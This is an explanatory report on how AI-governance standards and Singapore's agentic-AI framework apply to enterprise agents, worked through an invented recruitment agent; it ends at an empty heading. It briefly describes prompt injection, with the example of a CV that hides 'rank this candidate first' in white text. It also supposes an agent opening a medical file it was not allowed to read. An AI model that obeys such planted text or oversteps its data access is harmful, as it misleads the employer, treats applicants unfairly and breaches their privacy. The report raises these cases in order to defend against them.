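# Trustworthy AI standards and the responsible design of enterprise AI agents

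## What AI agents and trustworthy-AI standards are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps, calling tools and changing things outside itself, with little human input between steps. Companies deploy agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and screen job applicants. Trustworthy-AI standards are published documents that set out what an AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, should achieve. The aims are that someone is accountable for the results, people can intervene, and the system treats people fairly and keeps working when conditions change. Experts wrote most of these documents before companies began to deploy agents, so a designer who follows them has to work out what each general aim means for software that sends emails and edits databases on its own.

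### How an agent works

AI agents have no generally accepted definition. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. The paper describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. Tool calls are the main difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

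An invented case makes this concrete. A recruitment agent screens 10,000 job applications a year, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejections. Every figure given for it is an assumption, though the combination of tasks is realistic: Nannini and colleagues list it among the common uses of agents. Its working loop goes like this:

1. A recruiter gives the agent a goal: find five accountants to interview next week.
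2. The language model inside the agent produces a plan: fetch the applications, compare them with the job requirements, rank them, check the interviewers' calendars, send invitations.
3. The model issues a tool call, a structured request such as one for all open applications for the post. Ordinary software carries out the request.
4. The result, 140 applications, comes back and joins the text from which the model works.
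5. The model selects the next step. It may continue with the plan, retry, change course or hand the matter to a person. Unless it hands over, another tool call follows, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts of an agent. IMDA published it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, adding real-world case studies, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the January version, an agent has a model, written instructions and sometimes a memory, as a simple chatbot does. It also has planning, tools and protocols. Protocols are the agreed formats in which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other.

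IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide when and how to act. The two can vary independently. The recruitment agent might follow a detailed script but have write access to the whole applicant database, or it might choose its own method but have read-only access. An agent that operates a computer through the screen and browser, as a person would, has a very wide action-space because it doesn't need a specific tool for each action.

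An agentic system consists of one or more agents in use, together with their models, tools, memory, permissions and human overseers. Usage of this term also varies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, surveyed existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. In a summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over a long period.

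### Why acting differs from producing text

A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person relies on it, but an agent may have mistakenly created a calendar entry, sent an email or deleted a record before anyone checks. Most of the underlying faults are not new. IMDA points out that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of ordinary software and the false statements and biases of language models. When an agent can use tools, these faults can lead to wrong actions, actions beyond its authority, biased decisions, leaks of sensitive data and disruption to connected systems, for example when it deletes working code or floods another service with requests.

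Some actions are irreversible. If the recruitment agent drafts a rejection for a well-qualified candidate, a recruiter can delete the draft. Once the rejection has gone out, the employer can apologise, but the candidate may have accepted another job.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps an agent takes. Suppose the recruitment agent makes six tool calls per application, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 94%, which leaves roughly 585 of the year's 10,000 applications with at least one error. Real errors are rarely independent, because a wrong result at one step feeds into the next. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and other agents order too much or too little stock based on it.

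The recruiter in this example approved the goal, but nobody approved the 60,000 tool calls one by one. It is hard to see how anyone could, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Checking only the final answer is not enough, because the agent may have reached a good shortlist by doing something it should never have done, such as opening a medical file. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses language models by their outputs but agents by their entire sequence of actions, including tool use and recovery from errors.

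### What a standard is and who writes one

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), defines a standard as a document that specifies requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. The ICC represents businesses and wants regional standards to match international ones wherever possible. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write many of the international AI standards. In Europe, the committees CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the EU AI Act. The engineers' association IEEE also has its own standards.

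Part 1 of the *ISO/IEC Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out how an international standard is developed. A national standards body, a committee or one of a few other parties proposes a project. The countries that take an active part in the committee then vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee's members comment on it for at least eight weeks. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus. All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft, which is followed by a final draft and publication.

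In this procedure, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, and a sustained objection is not a veto.

At their usual lengths, the two votes and a single round of comments take 32 weeks, not counting drafting. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. Although standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw published standards, ICC concedes that standard-setting often moves more slowly than the technology. For example, Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers published surveys of attacks on agents only after the drafting cycle for Europe's AI cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents of January 2026 did not yet reflect their findings.

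### Requirements, guidance and certificates

Some standards contain requirements, written with "shall", while others contain only recommendations, written with "should". Auditors can check a company only against requirements. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a note for buyers about ISO's guidance on sustainable purchasing, says that offers to certify a company against that guidance "have no value", because ISO policy allows such assessment only against specific provisions written in a clear and auditable way. By the same rule, a company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard that contains requirements, but not against ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management.

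Standards also differ in subject. A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, how managers review risks and what happens after a failure. A process standard describes how to carry out one activity, such as an impact assessment. This is a documented study of how a system could affect people and society, begun before anyone builds the system. A product standard sets properties of the system itself, or ways to measure them. An employer with a sound complaints procedure and a thorough impact assessment could still use a recruitment agent that ranks equally qualified candidates differently, and would need to test the agent to find out.

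Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* distinguishes it from testing, which determines a characteristic of an object, usually in a laboratory, and from inspection, the regular checking of a product against set criteria. According to ISO, it writes standards but does not certify anyone. Separate certification bodies issue certificates, and accreditation bodies formally recognise those certifiers. Anyone who relies on a certificate needs to know what the auditor checked and against which requirements. For example, a certificate for an employer's management system is evidence about the employer's management, not a test result for the recruitment agent.

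### Where the principles come from

The aims behind these standards go back largely to two documents from 2019. One is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for which a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities prepared the ground. It contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
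- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, a heading that also covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but it is a standard in a looser sense than ISO's. It is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

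The other document is the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, by an expert group the European Commission appointed. The group started from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a result. From these it derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines had no legal force of their own, but *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) notes that the rules of the EU AI Act are meant to take them into account.

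In 2022 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 5723, a technical specification, which is an intermediate document that a committee can publish while agreement on a full standard is still pending. Raza and colleagues draw on it to describe trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable manner. Which characteristics count depends on the system, its technology and data, and the sector. An employer that sincerely intends its recruitment agent to be fair does not meet this definition through that intention alone, because nobody else can check it.

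The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary document that it is now revising. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and says that developers have to balance them. The table compares them with the OECD's principles and the European group's requirements.

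| Concern | OECD | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Separate principle, including traceability and risk management | Separate requirement | Shares a heading with transparency |
| Human oversight | Part of the human-rights principle | Separate requirement | No heading of its own |
| Fairness | Part of the human-rights principle | Separate requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | "Fair with harmful bias managed" |
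| Robustness, safety and security | One principle | One requirement | Three headings: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Transparency and explanation | One principle | One requirement | Two headings: accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Part of the human-rights principle | Separate requirement, with data governance | Separate heading |
| Society and environment | Separate principle | Separate requirement | No heading of its own |

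Most of the differences are in grouping. The one with practical consequences for agents is human oversight, which is not one of NIST's seven characteristics. A designer who used those characteristics as a checklist would have no item requiring that a person be able to stop the agent.

To an engineer, even the European group's "requirements" are principles, because they set broad aims without a test for meeting them. The OECD repeatedly qualifies its principles with phrases such as "appropriate to the context", which leaves the threshold to whoever applies them. A design requirement, by contrast, states what the system must do, or must be unable to do, and comes with a test, a threshold and an owner.

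### Provider, deployer and model supplier

Finding the owner means knowing which organisation controls which part of the agent. The provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. The model supplier makes the general-purpose model that the agent runs on. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects with separate duties. The model supplier and the agent's provider may therefore be different companies with different obligations.

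Suppose a software company builds the recruitment agent on a model it rents from an AI laboratory, and sells the agent to a retailer. The laboratory is the model supplier, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. One organization can also hold two roles. A retailer that develops the agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, and a laboratory that sells a finished agent under its own name is both model supplier and provider.

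Suppose the agent starts to reject applicants with gaps in their work history. The laboratory may have released a new version of the model that gives such gaps more weight. The software company may have instructed the agent to treat continuous employment as a sign of reliability. Or a recruiter at the retailer may have typed "no career breaks" into the job requirements. A rejected applicant could not tell which of these was the cause, and each organisation may hold only part of the evidence. The laboratory may never see the job requirements, and the retailer may be unable to inspect the model.

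IMDA warns that involving many parties can diffuse accountability, and advises organisations to define responsibilities clearly, including those of outside vendors. Under the OECD principle, accountability depends on each party's role, and the duty to manage risks also depends on the party's ability to act. On that reading, the retailer has to correct the job requirements, and the software company has to test a new version of the model before it reaches any applicant.

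## The international standards that apply to AI agents

No single international standard covers the work of both the software company that builds the recruitment agent and the retailer that uses it. The main AI standards deal with AI systems in general, and most have a narrow subject, such as how to run the organisation, how to assess effects on people or what to log. Most come from JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC set up in 2017. ISO lists the IEEE, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the bodies with formal links to the committee. A sister committee, SC 27, writes the security standards.

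| Document | Type | Design question | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system standard | Who in the organisation decides, checks and corrects? | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | How can the organisation find and treat AI risks? | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance | Whom could the agent affect, and how? | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Process standard | What work belongs to each stage of the agent's life? | Published December 2023 |
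| ISO/IEC 12792 | Taxonomy | What do other people need to know about the system? | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Technical standard | Which events should the system log, and in what form? | Final draft (stage reached by June 2026) |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance | How can people watch and control the system? | Draft (vote opened November 2025) |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | How could an attacker compromise the system? | Published October 2026 |
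| IEEE 7000 | Process standard | Which values should become requirements? | Published 2021 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | How do the separate risk tasks fit together? | Published January 2023, under revision |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 is the usual starting point because it contains requirements and applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy catalogue, gives three reasons why AI needs management beyond that of ordinary IT. AI systems may make decisions automatically in ways that are hard to explain. Their behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some continue to learn, so they can change while in use.

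The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their structure with ISO's standards for quality, security and privacy management. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a guide from a compliance vendor, outlines what they cover. For the retailer, they would work roughly like this:

- Clause 4, context: the retailer decides which AI systems the management system covers and what its own role is. For the recruitment agent, it is the deployer.
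- Clause 5, leadership: senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the retailer sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks, chooses how to treat them and plans how to assess the agent's effects on people.
- Clause 7, support: it provides the staff, training and documents that the plan needs.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the plan, and repeats the assessments when the agent changes significantly.
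- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it measures results and audits itself, and its managers review what they find.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and deals with their causes.

All of this commits the retailer to a procedure but lets it decide most of the content. If one employer suspends its agent when 1% of sampled rejections prove wrong and another waits until 10%, both could conform to the standard, because each sets its own risk criteria.

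Annex A adds a reference list of 38 controls, which are measures an organisation can take against a risk. The reference page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* lists the nine objectives they fall under: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. The life-cycle group is the largest, with nine controls. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice.

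An organisation need not adopt all 38. As Mohandas explains in a post for the association Women in CyberSecurity, it must write a statement of applicability that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The work starts with the risks. The organisation decides which measures would treat them, compares its choice with Annex A to see whether it has overlooked anything, and records the reasons. Part of the retailer's statement might contain these decisions:

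| Annex A group | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (A.5) | Include | The agent affects applicants' access to work |
| Life cycle (A.6) | Include monitoring and event logs, exclude development | The software company develops the agent, but the retailer runs it |
| Data (A.7) | Exclude most controls | The software company chooses the training data |
| Use (A.9) | Include | Recruiters need rules on what they may ask the agent to do |
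| Third parties (A.10) | Include | Two suppliers control parts of the agent |

The data exclusion would no longer be justified if the software company began to tune the ranking on the retailer's past hiring decisions, because the retailer would then be supplying training data. The retailer should also ask for the software company's own statement. For instance, a vendor that excluded the controls on event logs may be unable to reconstruct why an applicant was rejected.

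### Standards that supply the methods

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give detailed instructions for managing risk, so organisations can combine existing frameworks with their own experience. ISO/IEC 23894 provides one risk management method. It covers the whole life cycle, according to *International Standards on AI*, an October 2026 overview from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML).

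ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments, which examine how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. For an agent that screens job applicants, an impact assessment would start with the people it could wrongly reject, while the employer's risk register might put a lawsuit at the top. According to Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the guidance covers when and how to carry out an assessment, how to document it and how to connect it with risk management.

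ISO/IEC 5338 describes the life cycle processes of an AI system. It suits agents fairly well because it allows for systems that are only partly AI. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) explains that developers can apply established ISO software and systems standards to the conventional parts. In the recruitment agent, the language model that picks the next step is AI, but the program that checks a tool call and writes to the calendar is ordinary software. Buyers can also use ISO/IEC 5338 because it covers the acquisition of AI systems.

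ISO/IEC 12792 can help buyers decide what information to request from a vendor. It provides a taxonomy, a structured list of the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging. Its entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*) gives its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, so the text could still change.

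The draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is further behind. It gives guidance on how people can control and monitor AI systems, and extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. The project started in August 2023, according to *Information technology* from DIN, Germany's standards body. The 12-week vote on the draft opened 27 months later, on 24 November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*. Until it is published, designers have no ISO standard devoted to human oversight, one of the main concerns with agents.

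ISO/IEC 27090, which provides security guidance, was published on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the information-security firm IsecT, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, with about a page on each. They include theft of the model, poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. A job applicant could try prompt injection by hiding the words "rank this candidate first" in white text in a CV.

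The commentary criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding bugs, design flaws and insiders. The standard therefore offers little help to an employer whose agent, without being attacked, sends rejections to the wrong people because two records share a name.

IEEE 7000 describes a process for turning the values of the people concerned into system requirements. Related IEEE standards cover transparency, privacy and bias. NIST's framework has a wider scope and divides risk work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and possible harms, Measure covers tests, and Manage covers the response to risks. NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. OIML mentions a generative AI profile from 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. An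 organisation could structure its work around the four functions and take the detail from the ISO standards.

### Singapore's framework and AIUC-1

The most detailed government guidance on agents is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The January version already had four dimensions. For version 1.5, IMDA drew on comments from more than 60 companies and added multi-agent risks, advice on third-party agents and procedures for handling changes. The framework is one government's guidance, not an international standard, but its advice can be used anywhere.

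The first dimension is to assess and bound the risks before building anything. IMDA separates factors that make an error more harmful, such as irreversible actions or access to sensitive data, from factors that make one more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to untrusted websites. The organisation then limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces, such as blocking access to medical files, because an agent may not follow an instruction not to open them.

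Dayos, a company that sells automation software, gave IMDA an example from its own IT help desk. Dayos scored each type of request on three points: how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check every step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a cross-section of them. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs. It gives no error rate, so the example does not show how well the method works.

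The second dimension is human accountability. Inside the organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. Contracts set out the duties of outside suppliers. People approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation checks whether they are reviewing those actions properly. One indicator is how often reviewers overrule the agent. IMDA notes that a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may equally mean that the agent is usually right, and the framework gives no threshold for concern.

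X0PA, which sells recruitment software, applies this dimension to hiring. Recruiters and hiring managers keep control of shortlisting and final selection. The software gives them matching scores and reasons for each ranking, and X0PA trains them to expect certain errors, such as the software misreading an unusual career path. The case study describes these arrangements but does not report how often recruiters catch such errors.

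Technical controls and processes make up the third dimension. Before release, developers test whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should, and they repeat the tests because the same input can produce different behaviour. Testing these intermediate steps can reveal problems that a test of task completion alone would miss. When Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, it included personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases. The testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to use everything it received.

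IMDA advises organisations to roll out agents gradually after testing, monitor them continuously, and review changes in proportion to their risk. A small prompt edit may need only a light check, while a new model may need a full review.

The fourth dimension concerns end users. Applicants who deal with the recruitment agent should know that it is an agent, what it may decide and which person to contact. Recruiters who work with it also need training in how it fails and enough practice to screen applications themselves when it is out of service. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over the entry-level work in which people used to learn them.

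AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that links certification to insurance. Its requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Among other things, a company must restrict unsafe tool calls, have a third party test the agent's resistance to attack, and prepare plans for failures. The standard therefore comes closer to a test of the agent itself than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But national standards bodies do not vote on it, and its publisher has a commercial interest in its adoption. A buyer should read the individual requirements and test results before giving the certificate any weight.

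### Agent standards still in preparation

The other agent programmes are mostly plans, and a designer can follow them but not yet build to them.

The definition of an AI agent in ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terms, is unfinished. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a first amendment, on generative AI, as unpublished, with a European publication date of March 2027. A second amendment is expected to define agents. The committee registered that project on 26 October 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/AWI Amd 2*, though the entry does not give its subject. If the usual 36-month limit applies, the experts have until about October 2028 to bring it to the approval stage. Companies that sign contracts before then need to define "agent" themselves.

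IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, project P3709, has a promising scope because it covers a technical framework with specific requirements for agents in commercial use. The IEEE authorised the project on 10 September 2025, but the working group has not yet published a standard.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: support for industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST began by asking for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions with particular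 sectors from April, and promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead". According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), any guidelines will be voluntary and are meant to inform standards that industry then writes. The consultation papers contain questions and ideas, so a vendor cannot meaningfully claim to comply with the initiative based on them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Its focus group on trust and identity for humans and agentic AI covers how to establish which agent is acting and under what conditions others should trust it to act. The group first met in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026 and plans to meet again in Geneva in January. Its reports will not be standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. For the work to become a standard, the group's parent committee, Study Group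 17, would have to take it further.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has taken on a smaller part of the identity problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes a working group on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. Such authentication would let a calendar service check that a request came from the retailer's agent, but not whether the agent had permission to cancel an interview. Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the technical bodies than one might expect, because they work on different layers of the problem.

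### How to choose

Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules for an agent depend on its domain, the outside actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents work in the same basic way. The same reasoning can guide the choice of standards, once the organisation has established its own role:

1. Identify the role. A provider needs standards for building and testing the agent. A deployer needs standards for buying, using and supervising it.
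2. Identify the markets where the agent will operate. Binding law comes first, then the standards that support it, then voluntary frameworks.
3. Check the sector. Some uses carry extra legal duties, and sectors such as banking and medicine have their own standards.
4. List the agent's actions, and match each one to a document that addresses the harm it could cause.
5. Sort the results by status. Published requirements can go into a contract as they stand, but guidance and drafts need translation into specific terms.

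Suppose the retailer recruits only in the European Union. As a deployer, it has little use for most of ISO/IEC 5338, apart from the material on acquisition. It can use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its own responsibilities and ISO/IEC 42005 to examine the effects on applicants. Because it operates in the EU, the AI Act and the European standards written for it take priority over NIST's framework. Its sector adds more duties, since the Act classes recruitment agents of this kind as high-risk, as Nannini and colleagues explain. That leaves the agent's actions:

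| Action | What could go wrong | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Read applications | A CV contains hidden instructions | ISO/IEC 27090 |
| Rank candidates | Equally qualified people receive different treatment | ISO/IEC 42005, and the European standard on bias once it is ready |
| Book interviews | The agent changes the wrong calendar entry | Singapore's advice on limited access |
| Send rejections | A suitable candidate loses the job for good | Singapore's advice on approvals, and the draft ISO/IEC 42105 |
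| All of these | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | The draft ISO/IEC 24970 |

If the contract demands "conformity with ISO/IEC 24970" while the standard is still a draft, the parties may later disagree about which version they meant. The retailer would do better to list the records it wants, such as the time of every tool call, the data it used, who authorised it and its result. It can replace the list with a reference to the standard after publication.

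IMDA also advises organisations that buy agents to ask the vendor how it handles data, and to check whether each agent has its own identity, whether its access keys are limited and whether the logs cover tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these features, the buyer can choose another product or give the agent less to do. The pharmaceutical company MSD goes further and by default confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform. Under this rule, the retailer's agent could rank candidates inside the recruitment software but could not search the staff email system for information about them.

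### Are general standards enough?

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, concluded in a report quoted by Nannini and colleagues that the technical standards under development for the EU AI Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This conclusion applies only to the European drafts, and a standard that does not fully address a risk can still be useful.

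In *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) reviewed ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894, several technical ISO standards, NIST's framework and the IEEE 7000 series. They argue that the management standards prescribe procedures without specifying what the system's architecture must do, that the technical standards treat qualities such as robustness one at a time, and that neither group covers several agents working together. They have some interest in finding this gap because they propose their own framework to fill it, but they also report that ISO recognises the problem and has begun work on standards for multi-agent systems.

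Supporters of technology-neutral rules point to how quickly the technology changes. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's general definition of an AI system already covers agents, so lawmakers need not rewrite it for each new design. The draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and CEN and CENELEC say they have recognised the particular problems of agents within the neutral framework. The development of ISO/IEC 27090 also supports the case for neutral rules, since it began in 2022 and took about four years. A standard for agents begun at the same time would have been under way about two years before the release of the Model Context Protocol, now a common way to connect agents to tools.

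But slow drafting also hurts general standards, and a neutral rule is useful only if people can work out how it applies to their system. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They defend the neutral approach but accept that the European standards only partly address the difficulties of agents.

Multi-agent systems are a good test of the two positions. Suppose the software company splits the recruitment agent into three: one agent ranks applications, one books interviews and one writes to candidates. The ranking agent passes on a provisional list of five from 140 applications, but the writing agent treats the list as final and sends 135 rejections. Each agent had passed its own tests, but the two handled the list differently, a fault IMDA calls miscoordination.

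Under the general standards, if the software company has defined the three agents as one system, its risk assessment has to cover that system, and it should have looked for the risk of this failure. The standards don't include a method for doing so, but IMDA provides several: testing the agents together as well as separately, having them exchange structured messages instead of free text, and limiting the memory they share. A compulsory message field marked "provisional" or "final" might have prevented the 135 rejections.

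Such tests become harder as the number of agents grows. Three agents form three pairs, but Stability Solutions, another company in Singapore's case studies, runs 26 agents, which form 325 pairs, not counting interactions among three or more. IMDA also warns that some behaviour will not be predictable from tests of individual agents. No company is likely to test every combination, but guidance written for agents helps a designer choose which interactions to restrict or test.

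A candidate might have a personal agent arrange the interview by negotiating with the retailer's booking agent. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to one organisation's management system, so the retailer's controls cover only its own side of the exchange. According to ISO27001security, the scope of ISO/IEC 27090 excludes attacks by one AI system on another. Kang and colleagues propose a central layer that checks every message and enforces policies, but everyone involved would have to accept it, and the candidate has no obvious reason to. IMDA also acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test for when agents cross organisational boundaries.

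The critics therefore have the stronger case on methods, particularly where agents from different organisations interact, but they have not shown that agents need a separate set of basic duties. The retailer already has reason to assess risks, keep records and let people intervene, whether it runs one agent or 26. To deal with the candidate's agent, it also needs a shared way to verify who is acting and with what authority. The ITU, NIST and IETF groups have only begun to work on this problem. For now, the retailer can let outside agents propose interview times but require the candidate to confirm the booking.

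## Laws that give these standards legal effect

A law can attach a benefit to following a voluntary standard. The EU AI Act does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the provider as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. So far the Commission has cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The others are unfinished, although the rules they support will apply to recruitment agents from 2 December 2027.

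### From request to citation

EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to go through the procedure, which has six steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request that names the legal requirements to cover. It sent the first request for the AI Act in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. The European Commission lists ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.
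2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. Its experts come from industry, civil society and universities. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems early, but they do not write the standard.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft in an enquiry and then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) introduced a temporary shortcut for AI standards, which can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry.
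4. CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish the standard. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, questions how the software company behind the recruitment agent controls changes to its product. The company has to show that procedures it designed itself satisfy the Act, but if it follows a cited standard, the authority has to show that the company's procedures do not. This matters in recruitment because providers of employment systems assess their own conformity, and no outside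 body approves the agent before its release.

The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, and sources differ on which requirements EN 18286 covers. The Commission's standardisation request refers to a presumption for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is in Article 17. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the presumption more broadly, as covering the corresponding requirements and obligations. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 should therefore read the Commission's decision and the annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act.

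Because citing a standard has legal consequences, it also matters who writes it and who can see the work. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about its role, the transparency of the process and who gets to take part. She called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. The Commission's October proposals would speed up standardisation and give smaller companies a larger part in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The shortcut for AI standards shows a drawback of moving faster. When a draft skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version, so companies may gain a presumption of conformity from a text with known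 faults.

### What EN 18286 leaves uncovered

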